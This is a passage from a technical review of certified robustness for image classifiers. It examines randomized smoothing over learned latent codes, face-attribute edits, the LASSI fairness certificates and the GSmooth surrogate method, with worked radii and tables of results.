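Wong and Kolter suggest that the zero at radius 10.2 may reflect a limitation of the certification procedure. They estimate that a random code with σ = 3.19 has a length of about 23, close to the edge of the learned set, which has a radius of 28. This estimate seems to leave out the factor σ in the typical length of a Gaussian code, which is σ√n for n entries. With 500 entries, the typical length is about 22 for σ = 1 and 71 for σ = 3.19.

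With this correction, the problem is worse than they describe. At σ = 0.84, the random codes have length about 19 and lie inside the learned set. At σ = 1.22, the length is 27, just inside the edge, and at σ = 3.19 nearly all the codes lie far outside. The certificate remains valid because the theorem places no condition on the generator. But the classifier must then vote on images generated from codes outside the set, where nobody has measured the generator's quality, and the classifier's accuracy falls.

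This is largely due to the number of latent entries. To certify a radius R with 10,000 samples, σ must be at least R/3.2, so random codes with n entries have a length of at least R√n/3.2. With 500 entries, this is seven times the radius. With eight, as in the larger models of Robey and colleagues, it would be slightly less than the radius. Smoothing therefore works better with fewer latent entries, provided they can still describe the change.

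### What the radii cover

A radius of 3.9 contains most of the codes for defocus blur and JPEG compression, and Wong and Kolter reasonably call this a meaningful guarantee against these corruptions. The codes for snow, fog and frost lie beyond radius 5, which is farther out than any radius with a non-zero figure in the table.

Certifying a larger radius would require much more agreement in the vote. With σ = 3.19, a radius of 5 needs a pA of 94%, and a radius of 8 needs 99.4%. A larger σ would increase the maximum certifiable radius, but it would also move the random codes even farther outside the learned set. The experiment therefore gives useful certificates for the corruptions nearest the centre but almost none for the weather effects that motivated the learned model.

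### Certified labels under changing light

Wong and Kolter also certified a network for their task of labelling materials under changing light. They used σ = 6.90, chosen so that the largest possible radius is 17, the radius of the whole learned set. (The ratio of 17 to 6.90 matches the ceiling for 1,000 samples at the same confidence.)

The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of the pixels correctly under changed lighting. At a radius of 7.35, which contains half of the lighting changes, the certified accuracy was 12.4%. Locus Lab describes this as certifying 12% of the correct predictions, but the paper's figure is a share of all pixels, so about 40% of the correctly labelled pixels are certified to keep their label within that radius.

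The noise lowers accuracy here too. A network trained under a single fixed lamp, with no smoothing, labelled 37.2% of the pixels correctly, and one trained on adversarial lighting reached 41.7%. The latent code has 256 entries, so a random code at σ = 6.90 typically has length 110, more than six times the radius of the learned set. Still, some of the certificates for photographed lighting changes are far from trivial.

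### The certified vote and the deployed vote

All these certificates start from the original picture x. Suppose an attacker chooses a code z₀, and write η for the random noise. The theorem concerns the vote over the images

g(z₀ + η, x).

For every attacker's code z₀ shorter than the certified radius, the vote at z₀ is guaranteed to have the same winner as the vote at z₀ = 0. The noise is added to the attacker's code first, and the generator then acts once, on the original picture.

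A deployed system can't take this vote. It receives the changed picture x′ = g(z₀, x) and knows neither x nor z₀. If it runs the same procedure on the picture it has received, it votes over the images

g(η, x′) = g(η, g(z₀, x)).

Now the generator acts twice. The certificate carries over to the deployed system if the two expressions are equal for all codes, which means that latent codes must add under composition. This condition follows directly from the definitions. It is the rule for resolvable transformations again, with addition as the function γ. (Another known rule could also lead to a certificate, but generally with a different radius.)

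A generator that only brightens the image shows the difference. Let g(z, x) = (1 + z)x, with z₀ = 0.5 and a noise value of 0.5. The certified vote uses the image (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)x = 2.0x, while the deployed system uses 1.5 × 1.5x = 2.25x.

The difference can change the system's answer. In a toy example, the picture has a single value, x = 1, the noise has σ = 1, and the classifier answers A for values between −2 and 3.05 and B for all others. For the original picture, the noisy values are 1 + η and A wins 97.8% of the vote. The certified radius is therefore 2.02, which covers an attack with z₀ = 2 that changes the picture's value to 3. The certified vote is over 3 + η, where A still wins with 52%. But the deployed system votes over 3(1 + η) = 3 + 3η. These values are spread three times as widely, so A gets only 46% and the system answers B.

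Pixel noise never causes this problem, because adding z₀ and then η to a picture is the same as adding z₀ + η. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) prove that, for any parameterized transformation whose parameters add under composition, the usual radius holds for the smoothed classifier applied to the transformed image. They class plain parameter smoothing as a heuristic defence when the parameters don't add. Their examples are geometric changes such as rotation, but the argument applies equally to a learned generator. Hao and colleagues address this by adding further noise inside their surrogate network.

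### Do latent codes add?

Nothing in the training of a CVAE makes its codes add, and the prior network is one reason to expect that they don't. Suppose the decoder only added the code to the picture. With the prior network's mean μ(x) and standard deviations σ(x), the complete generator would be g(z, x) = x + μ(x) + σ(x)·z. The noise would enter the certified vote as σ(x)·η and the deployed vote as σ(x′)·η, and the deployed vote would include an extra shift μ(x′). The codes would add only if the prior network gave x′ a mean of zero and the same standard deviations as x.

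Adding codes would also make every change reversible. Setting η = −z₀ in the rule gives g(−z₀, g(z₀, x)) = g(0, x), so the opposite code would return any changed picture to the centre of the original's learned set. But pixelation turns many different pictures into the same blocks, and a second pass cannot determine which picture produced them. For Gaussian blur, Li and colleagues avoid this problem by using one-sided noise, whereas Gaussian noise on a latent code can be positive or negative.

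Another problem with the CIFAR-10 generator is that Wong and Kolter trained it to corrupt clean pictures. A deployed system would apply it to pictures that are already foggy or blurred, which it never received as inputs in training.

The deployed system isn't always less robust when codes don't add. Suppose a lighting code completely determined the new lighting, so that relighting a picture removed the effect of the old lighting. Then g(η, g(z₀, x)) would equal g(η, x), and the deployed vote would be the same whatever lighting the attacker chose. The lighting generator may behave partly like this, since Wong and Kolter trained it to turn one lighting of a scene into another. The deployed system could then be more robust than the certificate indicates, but the certificate wouldn't prove it.

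The accuracies of 92.5% and 92.6% on corrupted pictures are also encouraging. The corruption programs produced those pictures, and the smoothed classifier presumably had to work from them without the originals. This suggests that corrupting an already corrupted picture usually leaves it recognisable. But these accuracies are averages over fixed corruptions, so they give no guarantee against an attacker who searches for the worst latent code.

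### Bounding the composition error

For rotation, Fischer and colleagues bound the mismatch by a number E, measuring it as the pixel distance between a picture rotated twice and the same picture rotated once by the sum of the angles. They then smooth the classifier twice, using pixel noise to make it insensitive to changes of up to size E and noise on the angle to certify it against rotation. They certified rotations of up to 30° in either direction for half of the test pictures from a simplified version of ImageNet.

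The bound E need not hold for every noise value. If it fails with probability at most ρ, the radius becomes

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA − ρ) − Φ⁻¹(pB + ρ)).

For example, with pA = 0.95, pB = 0.05 and ρ = 0.02, the radius shrinks from 1.64σ to 1.48σ, so a moderately rare failure is tolerable.

The same approach could in principle work for a learned generator, with E as a bound on the distance between g(η, g(z₀, x)) and g(z₀ + η, x). Sampling the noise is easy, but the bound has to hold for every code z₀ that the attacker might choose. For rotation, Fischer and colleagues divide the range of angles into small intervals and calculate the largest error in each. A ball of 500-dimensional codes would have to be divided into far too many pieces, and bounds calculated through a deep generator would probably be loose.

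A system that has to certify each picture as it arrives also lacks the original x. For rotations, Fischer and colleagues calculate a set that contains every original that could have been rotated into the received picture, and bound the error over that set. After pixelation, such a set would include every picture with the same block averages.

A researcher who has the originals could at least measure how large the mismatch usually is by decoding both images for many random codes. Wong and Kolter define six quality measures for a learned set, but none of them includes this comparison.

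## Certifying edits of faces and other attributes

The latent directions of Wong and Kolter's generator have no names, so its certificates cover a mixture of corruptions. With a face generator, one can ask more specific questions, such as whether a classifier keeps its answer when the person in the picture looks older, turns their head or has paler skin. Each of these edits corresponds roughly to one direction in the latent space, so a few numbers describe the change and the noise needs only a few dimensions.

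### Edits as directions in latent space

Many face editors use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from photographs. StyleGAN, a GAN known for realistic faces, turns a latent code w with 512 entries into an image G(w).

*Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) introduced the editing method InterFaceGAN. It assumes that for any yes-or-no attribute, such as smiling, a flat boundary in the latent space separates the codes of faces with the attribute from the codes of faces without it. If n is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, the face G(w + tn) has more of the attribute as t grows and less as t falls.

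To find n, researchers generate many faces and label them with an attribute classifier. They then fit a linear support vector machine to the codes to find a boundary between faces with the attribute and faces without it, as *Talk-to-Edit* (2021) describes. A simpler method subtracts the average code of images without the attribute from the average code of images with it. Both methods use the same vector for every face.

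A direction rarely isolates one attribute. If most people with glasses in the data are older, moving towards "glasses" may also add wrinkles. For two known directions n₁ and n₂, *UnGANable* (2022) describes a partial remedy of moving along n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂ instead of n₁. This vector is perpendicular to n₂, so the code gets no closer to the boundary of the second attribute. The remedy doesn't address unlabelled attributes.

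### Face recognition under five edits

Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, tested face recognition networks with five InterFaceGAN directions: pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. They stack the directions as the rows of a matrix V, so five numbers δ describe an edit, and the edited face has the code w + Vᵀδ. Let F(w) be the probabilities that the recognition network assigns to all known identities when it sees G(w). The smoothed classifier is

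g(w, p) = E[F(w + Vᵀ(p + η))], with η drawn from N(0, Σ).

Here p is the edit already present in the face, η is the noise and Σ is its covariance matrix. The smoothed classifier returns the identity with the highest average probability.

A step of the same length changes a face more along some directions than along others. After looking at many generated faces, Pérez and colleagues set a budget for each direction, beyond which the face might no longer look like the same person. The budgets are 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.8 for smile and 0.2 for gender. Writing bᵢ for these budgets, an edit counts as identity-preserving if

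(δ₁/b₁)² + … + (δ₅/b₅)² ≤ 1.

These edits form an ellipsoid. The gender budget limits the largest ball that fits inside it to a radius of 0.2, and the ellipsoid has about 62 times that ball's volume. A larger ball would include edits that change the person. Pérez and colleagues therefore also tried noise proportional to each attribute's budget, with more for smile and less for gender.

They prove that the prediction stays the same for every edit δ with

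√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where pA and pB are the two highest average probabilities. With w fixed, g depends only on the five entries of p. Dividing each entry by the standard deviation of its noise gives the case of equal noise, to which the radius of Cohen and colleagues applies. Undoing the division stretches the certified ball into an ellipsoid.

If the noise along each direction has a standard deviation equal to the budget, and pB = 1 − pA, the certificate covers every identity-preserving edit once pA reaches 84%. But the noise acts along all five directions at once, so only about 4% of the random faces are identity-preserving. The classifier would have to recognise a person mostly from faces that may no longer look like that person. Halving the standard deviation raises the share of identity-preserving faces to 45%, but it also raises the required pA to 97.7%.

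### Attacks and certificates for face recognition

Pérez and colleagues generated 100,000 identities with StyleGAN, one image each. They tested how well three existing networks, ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet, matched an edited face to the correct identity. They attacked 5,000 faces and tried to certify 500, using 10,000 noisy samples for each certificate.

A gradient-based attack within the ellipsoid reduced ArcFace's accuracy to 84.9% and that of the FaceNet versions to 76.9% and 71.0%. The networks were most vulnerable to changes in eyeglasses. When the attack could change only that attribute, the less robust FaceNet version fell to 86.2%, compared with 98.7% when it could change only gender. Another attack searched for the smallest edit that would fool the network. It succeeded on every face, but for ArcFace only three of its 5,000 edits were within the ellipsoid. The gradient-based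 attack found 753 there, so ArcFace's measured robustness could be 99.9% or 84.9%, depending on the attack.

Pérez and colleagues call the certified accuracy within the identity-preserving region "remarkably low" and conclude that stronger attacks can fool these networks. This conclusion doesn't follow, because a failed certificate may only mean that the proof is too weak. The certificates also apply to the smoothed classifiers, whereas the attacks targeted the original networks. Low certified accuracy was likely anyway, since nobody had trained the networks on noisy faces.

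Matching the noise to the budgets did not help either. To compare ellipsoids with balls, Pérez and colleagues measure each ellipsoid by the radius of a ball of equal volume. The whole identity-preserving region has a radius of 0.46 on this scale. The average certified radius was smaller with unequal noise than with equal noise, and they suggest this may be because Σ was poorly chosen.

### LASSI: edits with an invertible generator

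*Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) uses latent edits to certify fairness, which here means that a classifier gives the same answer for two people who differ only in, say, skin tone. The method, LASSI, uses Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is a reversible generative model, so its encoder E turns an image into a latent code and its decoder D turns the code back into exactly the same image.

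The people similar to x are the points on a line segment in the latent space:

S(x) = {E(x) + t·a : |t| ≤ ε}.

In most of the experiments, a is the average code of faces with the attribute minus the average code of faces without it, and ε is 1. To edit several attributes, the method adds a multiple of each attribute's vector.

Because the flow is reversible, these edits have the composition rule that the latent codes of a CVAE lack. An edit of strength t turns x into D(E(x) + ta). Encoding the result gives E(x) + ta, so a further edit of strength s gives D(E(x) + (t + s)a). Because the strengths add, the edit is a resolvable transformation, and a deployed system that receives the edited image can sample from exactly the distribution that the certificate describes. Peychev and colleagues' proof depends on this step.

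In LASSI, a data producer trains a network that turns the latent code into a representation of 512 numbers. A data consumer then trains a classifier on these representations, without needing to know which attributes the producer wants to protect. To certify a prediction, the producer bounds how far the representation can move as the latent code moves along the segment, and the consumer shows that a movement of that size doesn't change the classifier's prediction.

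### Center smoothing

The producer's network returns a vector, so there are no class labels to count in a vote. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) instead adds Gaussian noise to the input, computes the output for each noisy copy, and returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the outputs.

This centre can move by at most 2r if a ball of radius r around its original position would still contain more than half of the outputs after any allowed change to the input. At the changed input, the smallest ball containing half of the outputs then has a radius of at most r. Since this ball contains half of the outputs and the original ball contains more than half, the two must overlap, so their centres are at most 2r apart.

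The bound of Cohen and colleagues gives the value of r. If the input can move by up to ε and the noise has standard deviation σ, a ball that contains a share Φ(ε/σ) of the original outputs will still contain at least half of the outputs after the move, so the ball must contain slightly more than this share. For LASSI, with ε = 1 and σ = 0.65, the share is 94%. The algorithm estimates r from samples and adds a margin for sampling error. Since the smallest ball is hard to compute exactly, the algorithm centres the ball on the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the bound from 2r to 3r.

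We call this bound d. The consumer adds Gaussian noise to the representation and computes the usual certified radius R for the classifier. If d is smaller than R, every image on the segment receives the same class. The two parts of the certificate can fail with probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, so the whole certificate holds with a probability of at least 98.9%.

### How LASSI keeps the movement small

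With a network trained only to detect smiles, d averaged 33 for edits of skin tone. Lowering the producer's noise from 0.65 to 0.5 raised the average to 42, because the ball then had to contain 98% of the outputs. The consumer takes 100,000 samples, so R is at most 3.8 times the standard deviation of the consumer's noise. For R to reach 33, that standard deviation would have to be almost 9, but LASSI scales the entries of the representation to a standard deviation of 1.

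Peychev and colleagues therefore change the training. For each face, they draw ten random points on the segment and penalise the largest distance between any of these points' representations and the original's. They could then certify 97.1% of validation faces for skin tone with consumer noise of only 0.25, so d was below 1 for nearly all of them. Smoothing provides the proof, but most of LASSI's gain thus comes from this training.

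The main experiments used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, at 64 × 64 pixels. The table gives results for detecting smiles in 312 test images. The second baseline was trained on edited images without the distance penalty.

| Edit | Certified, ordinary training | Certified, training on edited images | Certified, LASSI | Accuracy, LASSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pale skin | 0.6% | 12.2% | 98.0% | 85.9% |
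| Young | 38.2% | 43.0% | 98.8% | 86.3% |
| Blond hair | 3.4% | 9.4% | 94.7% | 86.4% |
| Heavy makeup | 0.4% | 13.7% | 91.3% | 85.6% |
| Pale skin, young and blond hair together | 0.0% | 3.6% | 86.5% | 85.5% |

The certified percentages include images that the classifier consistently gets wrong, so they are not certified accuracies. A classifier that always answered "smiling" would score 100%. For pale skin, the two LASSI figures still imply that at least 83.9% of the images are both correctly labelled and certified. The accuracy itself is somewhat low compared with the 90.9% reached by an ordinary network working directly from the pixels.

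The certified share was lower for larger images and harder tasks. At 128 × 128 pixels, it fell to 70.6% for pale skin. On FairFace, a face dataset balanced by race, Peychev and colleagues edited along a direction for the label "Black" with ε = 0.5. They certified 95.0% of faces when classifying people as older or younger than 30, and 65.9% when classifying them into nine age groups.

A certificate for an attribute such as pale skin has to specify the vector, because different vectors for the same attribute can change the image in different ways. For pale skin, ordinary training gave 0.6% with the difference of averages and 34.0% with the vector perpendicular to a linear boundary, although the longest edits were about equally long (11.5 and 10). It gave 89.0% with vectors that also allow for correlation between skin tone and smiling. The difference of averages probably changes other features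 along with skin tone.

Peychev and colleagues also tested LASSI on 3D Shapes, computer-generated images in which an object appears at 15 known orientations. They certified the predicted object colour for 81.3% of 300 test images. For one image, the prediction differed across the 15 true versions, and LASSI had certified none of them. This is encouraging, but only that one image could have revealed a wrong certificate.

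### Giving a real photograph a latent code

Pérez and colleagues knew the latent code of every face because StyleGAN had generated the faces. For a photograph, one must first find a code that reproduces it, a step called inversion. *ReGANIE* (2023) describes two approaches for GANs. One adjusts a code by gradient descent until the generated image resembles the photograph, and the other trains an encoder to predict the code. The encoders have limited accuracy. *High-Fidelity GAN Inversion for Image Attribute Editing* (2021) compares inversion to lossy compression, since a small code can't hold every detail of a picture.

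A larger code reproduces the photograph better but tends to make editing worse. StyleGAN's extended latent space, W+, has a separate code for each layer of the generator. According to *Pivotal Tuning for Latent-based Editing of Real Images* (2021), W+ gives the most faithful reconstructions, but the same edits work less well in W+ than in the original space.

If inversion gives a photograph x the code ŵ, the certificate covers the images G(ŵ + Vᵀδ) for all sufficiently small δ. These are edits of the reconstruction and may not include x itself, so even the prediction for the unedited photograph has no guarantee. Pixel noise could in principle cover the difference between x and its reconstruction, but only if that difference is small. An error of 1% of the pixel range at every pixel of a 224 × 224 colour image is already an ℓ2 distance of 3.9, and pixel noise can certify that radius for few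 ImageNet pictures at best.

Inversion also affects the deployed system, which has to recover a code from the edited image. Any error in that recovery can move the code along all 512 dimensions, but the certificate of Pérez and colleagues covers movement along only five directions.

An invertible flow avoids both problems because the photograph and every edited version have exact codes. The guarantee strictly covers only unrounded images, since saving an edited image to a file rounds its pixel values and moves its code slightly off the segment. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, but its reconstructions are not exact. Invertibility does not make the edits realistic, however. Peychev and colleagues chose ε = 1 after inspecting the decoded images, and they acknowledge that the segment may leave out people whom an observer would consider similar.

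### Named concepts and diffusion models

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (*Interpretable but Fragile?*, 2026) certify classifiers on images generated by StyleGAN and BigGAN, another GAN, so they need no inversion. They compare ordinary classifiers with concept bottleneck models, which predict nameable attributes and derive the class from them. The generators contain a layer with an "on" and an "off" value for each of 15 bird attributes or 18 general ones, and swapping the values edits the image. They add Gaussian noise to the latent code, but also flip each attribute independently with probability ρ and certify how many attributes can be flipped without changing the prediction.

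With ρ = 0.1, an attacker who flips one attribute can multiply the probability of a wrong label by at most 0.9/0.1 = 9. The prediction is therefore safe against one flip if pA is above 94.4%, and against two if it is above 99.4%. Zhang and colleagues found that which type of classifier could withstand more flips depended on the task.

As of October 2026, no published certificate appears to cover edits made by a diffusion model. Recent work combines diffusion models with smoothing for other purposes. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses a diffusion model to remove noise from the image before classification, and *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) aims for similar benefits with less computation, but both concern small pixel changes. *Cert-LAS* (2026) smooths a diffusion model's weights to certify a watermark that identifies the model's owner.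 *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) classifies synthesised views of a radar image and reports better accuracy under attack.

The smoothing theorem would allow a diffusion model as the generator, provided the edit has a numerical strength to which noise can be added. A written instruction such as "make her look older" has no such number. Certifying one picture would also require 500,000 passes through the diffusion network, assuming 10,000 samples and an editor that takes 50 steps per image.

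## Replacing the transformation by a trained surrogate network

GSmooth, the method of Hao and colleagues, replaces the transformation with a surrogate network trained to imitate it, and adds extra noise to an inner layer of that network to compensate for the missing composition rule. Its certificate covers a vote that starts from the received picture, whereas the certificate for a generator whose latent codes don't add covers a vote that starts from the original picture, which a deployed system never receives. GSmooth's certified radius is also easier to interpret than a latent distance because it is in units of the transformation parameter, such as blur radius.

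### The surrogate

The surrogate takes a picture x and a transformation parameter θ and returns the changed picture. It has the form

τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₂ encodes the picture as an array with one number per pixel value, and F₁ encodes the parameter as an array of the same size. The network adds the two arrays, and H turns the sum, which we call the inner code, into the changed picture. F₁ and F₂ have only a few convolutional or linear layers. H is a U-Net, an image-to-image network that shrinks its input to capture the overall content and then enlarges it, with shortcuts that preserve fine detail.

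Hao and colleagues generate each training pair by taking a picture, drawing a random parameter and running the program that computes the real change. They train the surrogate to minimise the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between the pixels of its picture and those of the program's picture. They found that this loss gave more accurate results than the alternatives, as earlier work on enlarging images had.

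The method therefore needs a program that performs the change, but the program doesn't have to be analysed mathematically. The surrogate also has an easier task than Wong and Kolter's generator because it receives the parameter as an input, whereas the generator had to learn from the image pairs how one change differs from another.

In practice, F₁ can be linear, F₁(θ) = A₁θ + b₁, and Hao and colleagues found that this did not reduce the surrogate's accuracy. If θ is a single number, increasing it moves the inner code along a straight line at constant speed. H must then turn this movement into a realistic blur.

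### Why the parameter noise is not enough

As in earlier methods, the smoothed classifier draws θ at random, here from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ₁. This noise would be enough for a transformation with a composition rule.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. For a blur with one parameter θ, the inner codes of the original picture lie on a line in a 3,072-dimensional space as θ varies, and those of the attacked picture lie on a parallel line. If the blur followed an additive composition rule and the surrogate reproduced it, the two lines could coincide, and the two distributions of noisy codes would overlap. Otherwise the lines may be separate, even if only by a tiny distance. A base classifier could then label every point on one line "frog" and every point on the other "ship", so the vote on the attacked picture could not be inferred from the vote on the original.

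GSmooth therefore adds a random number to every entry of the inner code. These numbers form the augmented noise θ′ and come from independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ₂. They turn each thin line of codes into a cloud that extends in every direction, so the clouds of two nearby lines overlap. The smoothed classifier averages the base classifier's scores over the pictures

H(A₁θ + b₁ + θ′ + F₂(x))

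and returns the class with the highest average.

A deployed system can compute this average for any picture it receives by encoding the picture once with F₂, then running H and the base classifier for each pair of noise values. The system has to keep the surrogate even if the original program is faster, because the augmented noise exists only inside the surrogate. For the same reason, the augmented noise used to train the base classifier comes from the surrogate, but the parameter noise can come from either the surrogate or the program.

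Fischer and colleagues also paired parameter noise with pixel noise for rotation. GSmooth instead pairs parameter noise with noise in the inner code, and combines the two in a single vote.

### From an attack to a shift in the noise

Suppose the attacker chooses the parameter ξ, so the system receives the picture y(ξ) = τ(ξ, x). The smoothed classifier then averages over the pictures

H(A₁θ + b₁ + θ′ + F₂(y(ξ))).

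Only the last term depends on the attacker. If ξ changes by a small amount dξ, this term moves by J dξ, where J = ∂F₂(y(ξ))/∂ξ is the matrix of its derivatives. We can split the movement into two parts:

J dξ = A₁dξ + (J − A₁)dξ.

Increasing θ by dξ would move the inner code by exactly A₁dξ. Increasing θ′ by (J − A₁)dξ would supply the rest, called the residual. The attacker's step therefore has the same effect on the vote as a shift in the joint noise (θ, θ′), and the overlap argument of randomized smoothing applies again.

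The size of the shift matters relative to the noise. In standard deviations, the shift in θ has length ‖dξ‖/σ₁, and the shift in θ′ has length at most ‖J − A₁‖·‖dξ‖/σ₂. (The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.) Since the two kinds of noise are independent, the lengths combine as the sides of a right-angled triangle. For each unit that ξ moves, the total shift is at most

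M* = max over ξ of √(1/σ₁² + ‖∂F₂(y(ξ))/∂ξ − A₁‖²/σ₂²).

The maximum runs over all attack parameters that the certificate is meant to cover. Finding it requires a search for the largest residual.

With Gaussian noise, a shift of one standard deviation changes Φ⁻¹ of any smoothed score by at most one. As the attack parameter goes from zero to ξ, Φ⁻¹ of the winning score can therefore fall by at most M*‖ξ‖, and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's score can rise by at most the same amount. The prediction is safe until the two meet, so the certified radius is

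R = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))/(2M*).

This is Corollary 1 of Hao and colleagues. Their Theorem 2 also allows a nonlinear F₁ and other noise distributions. For these, the difference Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) becomes the integral of 1/s(p) from pB to pA, where s(p) is the steepest slope a smoothed score can have when its value is p under the chosen noise.

The derivation starts from ξ = 0, where the surrogate should return the original image, but a trained network does this only approximately. Strictly speaking, pA and pB should therefore be computed on the image τ(0, x) rather than on x.

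### A worked radius

Take σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 0.1, and a residual norm of at most 0.3. The parameter noise contributes 1/0.25² = 16 to the sum under the square root, and the residual contributes (0.3/0.1)² = 9, so M* = √25 = 5. If pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is

R = (1.28 + 1.28)/(2 × 5) ≈ 0.256.

With no residual, M* would be 4 and the radius would be 0.320, the same as in ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.25. The lack of a composition rule reduces the radius by a fifth in this example.

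More augmented noise makes this reduction in the radius smaller. If pA and pB stayed the same, the radius would be 0.300 with σ₂ = 0.2 and only 0.178 with σ₂ = 0.05. In practice they change, because the noise also damages the picture. With σ₂ = 0.1 and 3,072 entries, the augmented noise typically has length 5.5, while an attack of size 0.256 causes a residual movement of at most 0.077. The noise is about 70 times as long because it spreads over every direction, whereas the attack moves the inner code along a single path.

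### What the residual measures

The residual shows how well F₂ can undo H. Suppose F₂ always recovered the inner code from which H made a picture, up to the constant b₁. After an attack with parameter ξ, F₂ would then return the original picture's code plus A₁ξ. Adding A₁θ would give the same inner code as a single change with parameter θ + ξ, so the surrogate's changes would compose additively and the residual would be zero.

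A change in contrast is a simple example. If F₂ takes the logarithm of each pixel value, H takes the exponential and F₁(θ) = θ for every pixel, the surrogate multiplies every pixel value by e^θ. The logarithm undoes the exponential exactly, so the parameters of two successive contrast changes add in the inner code. LASSI, the fairness method of Peychev and colleagues, similarly gets its composition rule from a reversible generator.

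An accurate surrogate for defocus blur can't have a zero residual everywhere, because then applying it twice would be the same as applying it once with the sum of the two parameters, which isn't true of real defocus blur. The residual can still be small or large, depending on how F₂ encodes an already blurred picture. The L1 loss doesn't control the size of the residual, since it only compares output pictures. A penalty on the residual during training would be a natural addition, and a penalty of this kind accounted for most of the gain in LASSI.

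The split between the two noises is also somewhat arbitrary. Hao and colleagues assign the whole step dξ to θ and leave the remainder to θ′. But the surrogate adds the two noises before the base classifier is applied, so any other division of the same movement gives an equally valid proof. Suppose A₁ in the worked example has length 1 and the residual is perpendicular to it. If θ accounts for only 86% of the step and θ′ for everything else, the bound on the shift falls from 5 to 4.77 and the radius rises from 0.256 to 0.268. The formula for M* is therefore slightly looser than necessary, and looser still if changes in θ barely move the inner code.

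### Certified accuracy for blur and pixelation

Hao and colleagues tested GSmooth on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The base classifier was a 110-layer residual network. The table shows certified accuracy for four changes that have no composition rule, including rotational blur, the circular smear left by a camera that turns about its line of sight. The figures are for the real transformations, after a correction for the surrogate's error.

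| Change | Parameter up to | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotational blur | 10 | 95.9% | 39.7% | 27.2% |
| Defocus blur | 5 | 89.2% | 25.0% | 13.1% |
| Zoom blur | 0.5 | 93.9% | 44.6% | 14.2% |
| Pixelation | 0.5 | 87.1% | 45.3% | 30.2% |

The MNIST results are high, but a handwritten digit remains recognisable under heavy blur. On CIFAR-10, the method certifies fewer than half the pictures for any of the four changes. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, so even the 13.1% for defocus blur is well above chance.

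Hao and colleagues give no units for the blur and pixelation parameters, so it is hard to say how severe these changes are. If the defocus radius is in pixels, a radius of 5 spreads each point of light over a disc about ten pixels wide, almost a third of the width of a CIFAR picture. A much smaller defocus radius would probably give a much higher certified accuracy.

The missing units also make it hard to compare one change with another. Hao and colleagues conclude that pixelation and blurs without a composition rule are harder to certify than changes that have a rule or nearly have one. The CIFAR-10 results fit this conclusion, but on CIFAR-100 they certified 27.2% of pictures for rotational blur and 30.2% for pixelation, compared with 22.1% for Gaussian blur, which has a composition rule. The ranking evidently depends on the chosen ranges as well as on whether a change has a composition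 rule.

### The price of a general method

GSmooth also covers the changes for which Li and colleagues had already found certificates with TSS. The next table compares the two methods.

| Change | Parameter up to | CIFAR-10, GSmooth | CIFAR-10, TSS | CIFAR-100, GSmooth | CIFAR-100, TSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 4 | 67.4% | 63.6% | 22.1% | 21.0% |
| Translation | 20 | 82.2% | 80.8% | 42.2% | 41.3% |
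| Brightness and contrast | 0.4 | 82.5% | 82.4% | 42.3% | 41.4% |
| Rotation | 10° | 65.6% | 70.6% | 33.2% | 36.7% |
| Scaling | 0.3 | 54.3% | 58.8% | 31.2% | 37.8% |

Blur, translation, brightness and contrast have a composition rule, so GSmooth needs neither a surrogate nor augmented noise for them and works in much the same way as TSS. GSmooth's small advantages over TSS on these transformations probably come from training and the choice of noise. For CIFAR-100, Hao and colleagues re-implemented TSS.

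Rotation and scaling test the surrogate better, because TSS handles them with bounds that Li and colleagues derived by hand. TSS's certified accuracy is about 5 percentage points higher than the surrogate's on CIFAR-10, 3.5 to 6.6 points higher on CIFAR-100, and less than 2 points higher on MNIST, where the rotations go up to 50°. Hao and colleagues suggest that the hand-derived bound for rotation is tighter than theirs. A learned surrogate thus avoids a separate derivation but gives moderately lower certified accuracy, so TSS remains the better choice for changes that have already been analysed well.

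DeepG bounds the possible pixel values under a geometric change and uses no random noise. It came close to GSmooth on one of these tests, certifying 62.5% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°, but it certified none of them for scaling.

### Attacks on the smoothed classifier

Hao and colleagues also attacked their CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attack follows the gradient of the classifier's error with respect to the transformation parameter, averaged over many noise draws to reduce the effect of randomness.

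| Change | Ordinary network under attack | GSmooth under attack | GSmooth, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 16.6% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| Rotational blur | 33.1% | 45.0% | 39.7% |
| Pixelation | 38.2% | 49.2% | 45.3% |
| Rotation | 65.4% | 68.4% | 65.6% |
| Gaussian blur | 3.4% | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| Brightness | 9.6% | 85.9% | 82.5% |
| Translation | 4.2% | 87.5% | 82.2% |

Accuracy under attack is never more than 5.3 points above certified accuracy, and for defocus blur the gap is only half a point. This is better evidence that the certificates are tight than the argument Hao and colleagues give, which is that accuracy under attack is always higher than certified accuracy. That would be true of any valid certificate, however loose.

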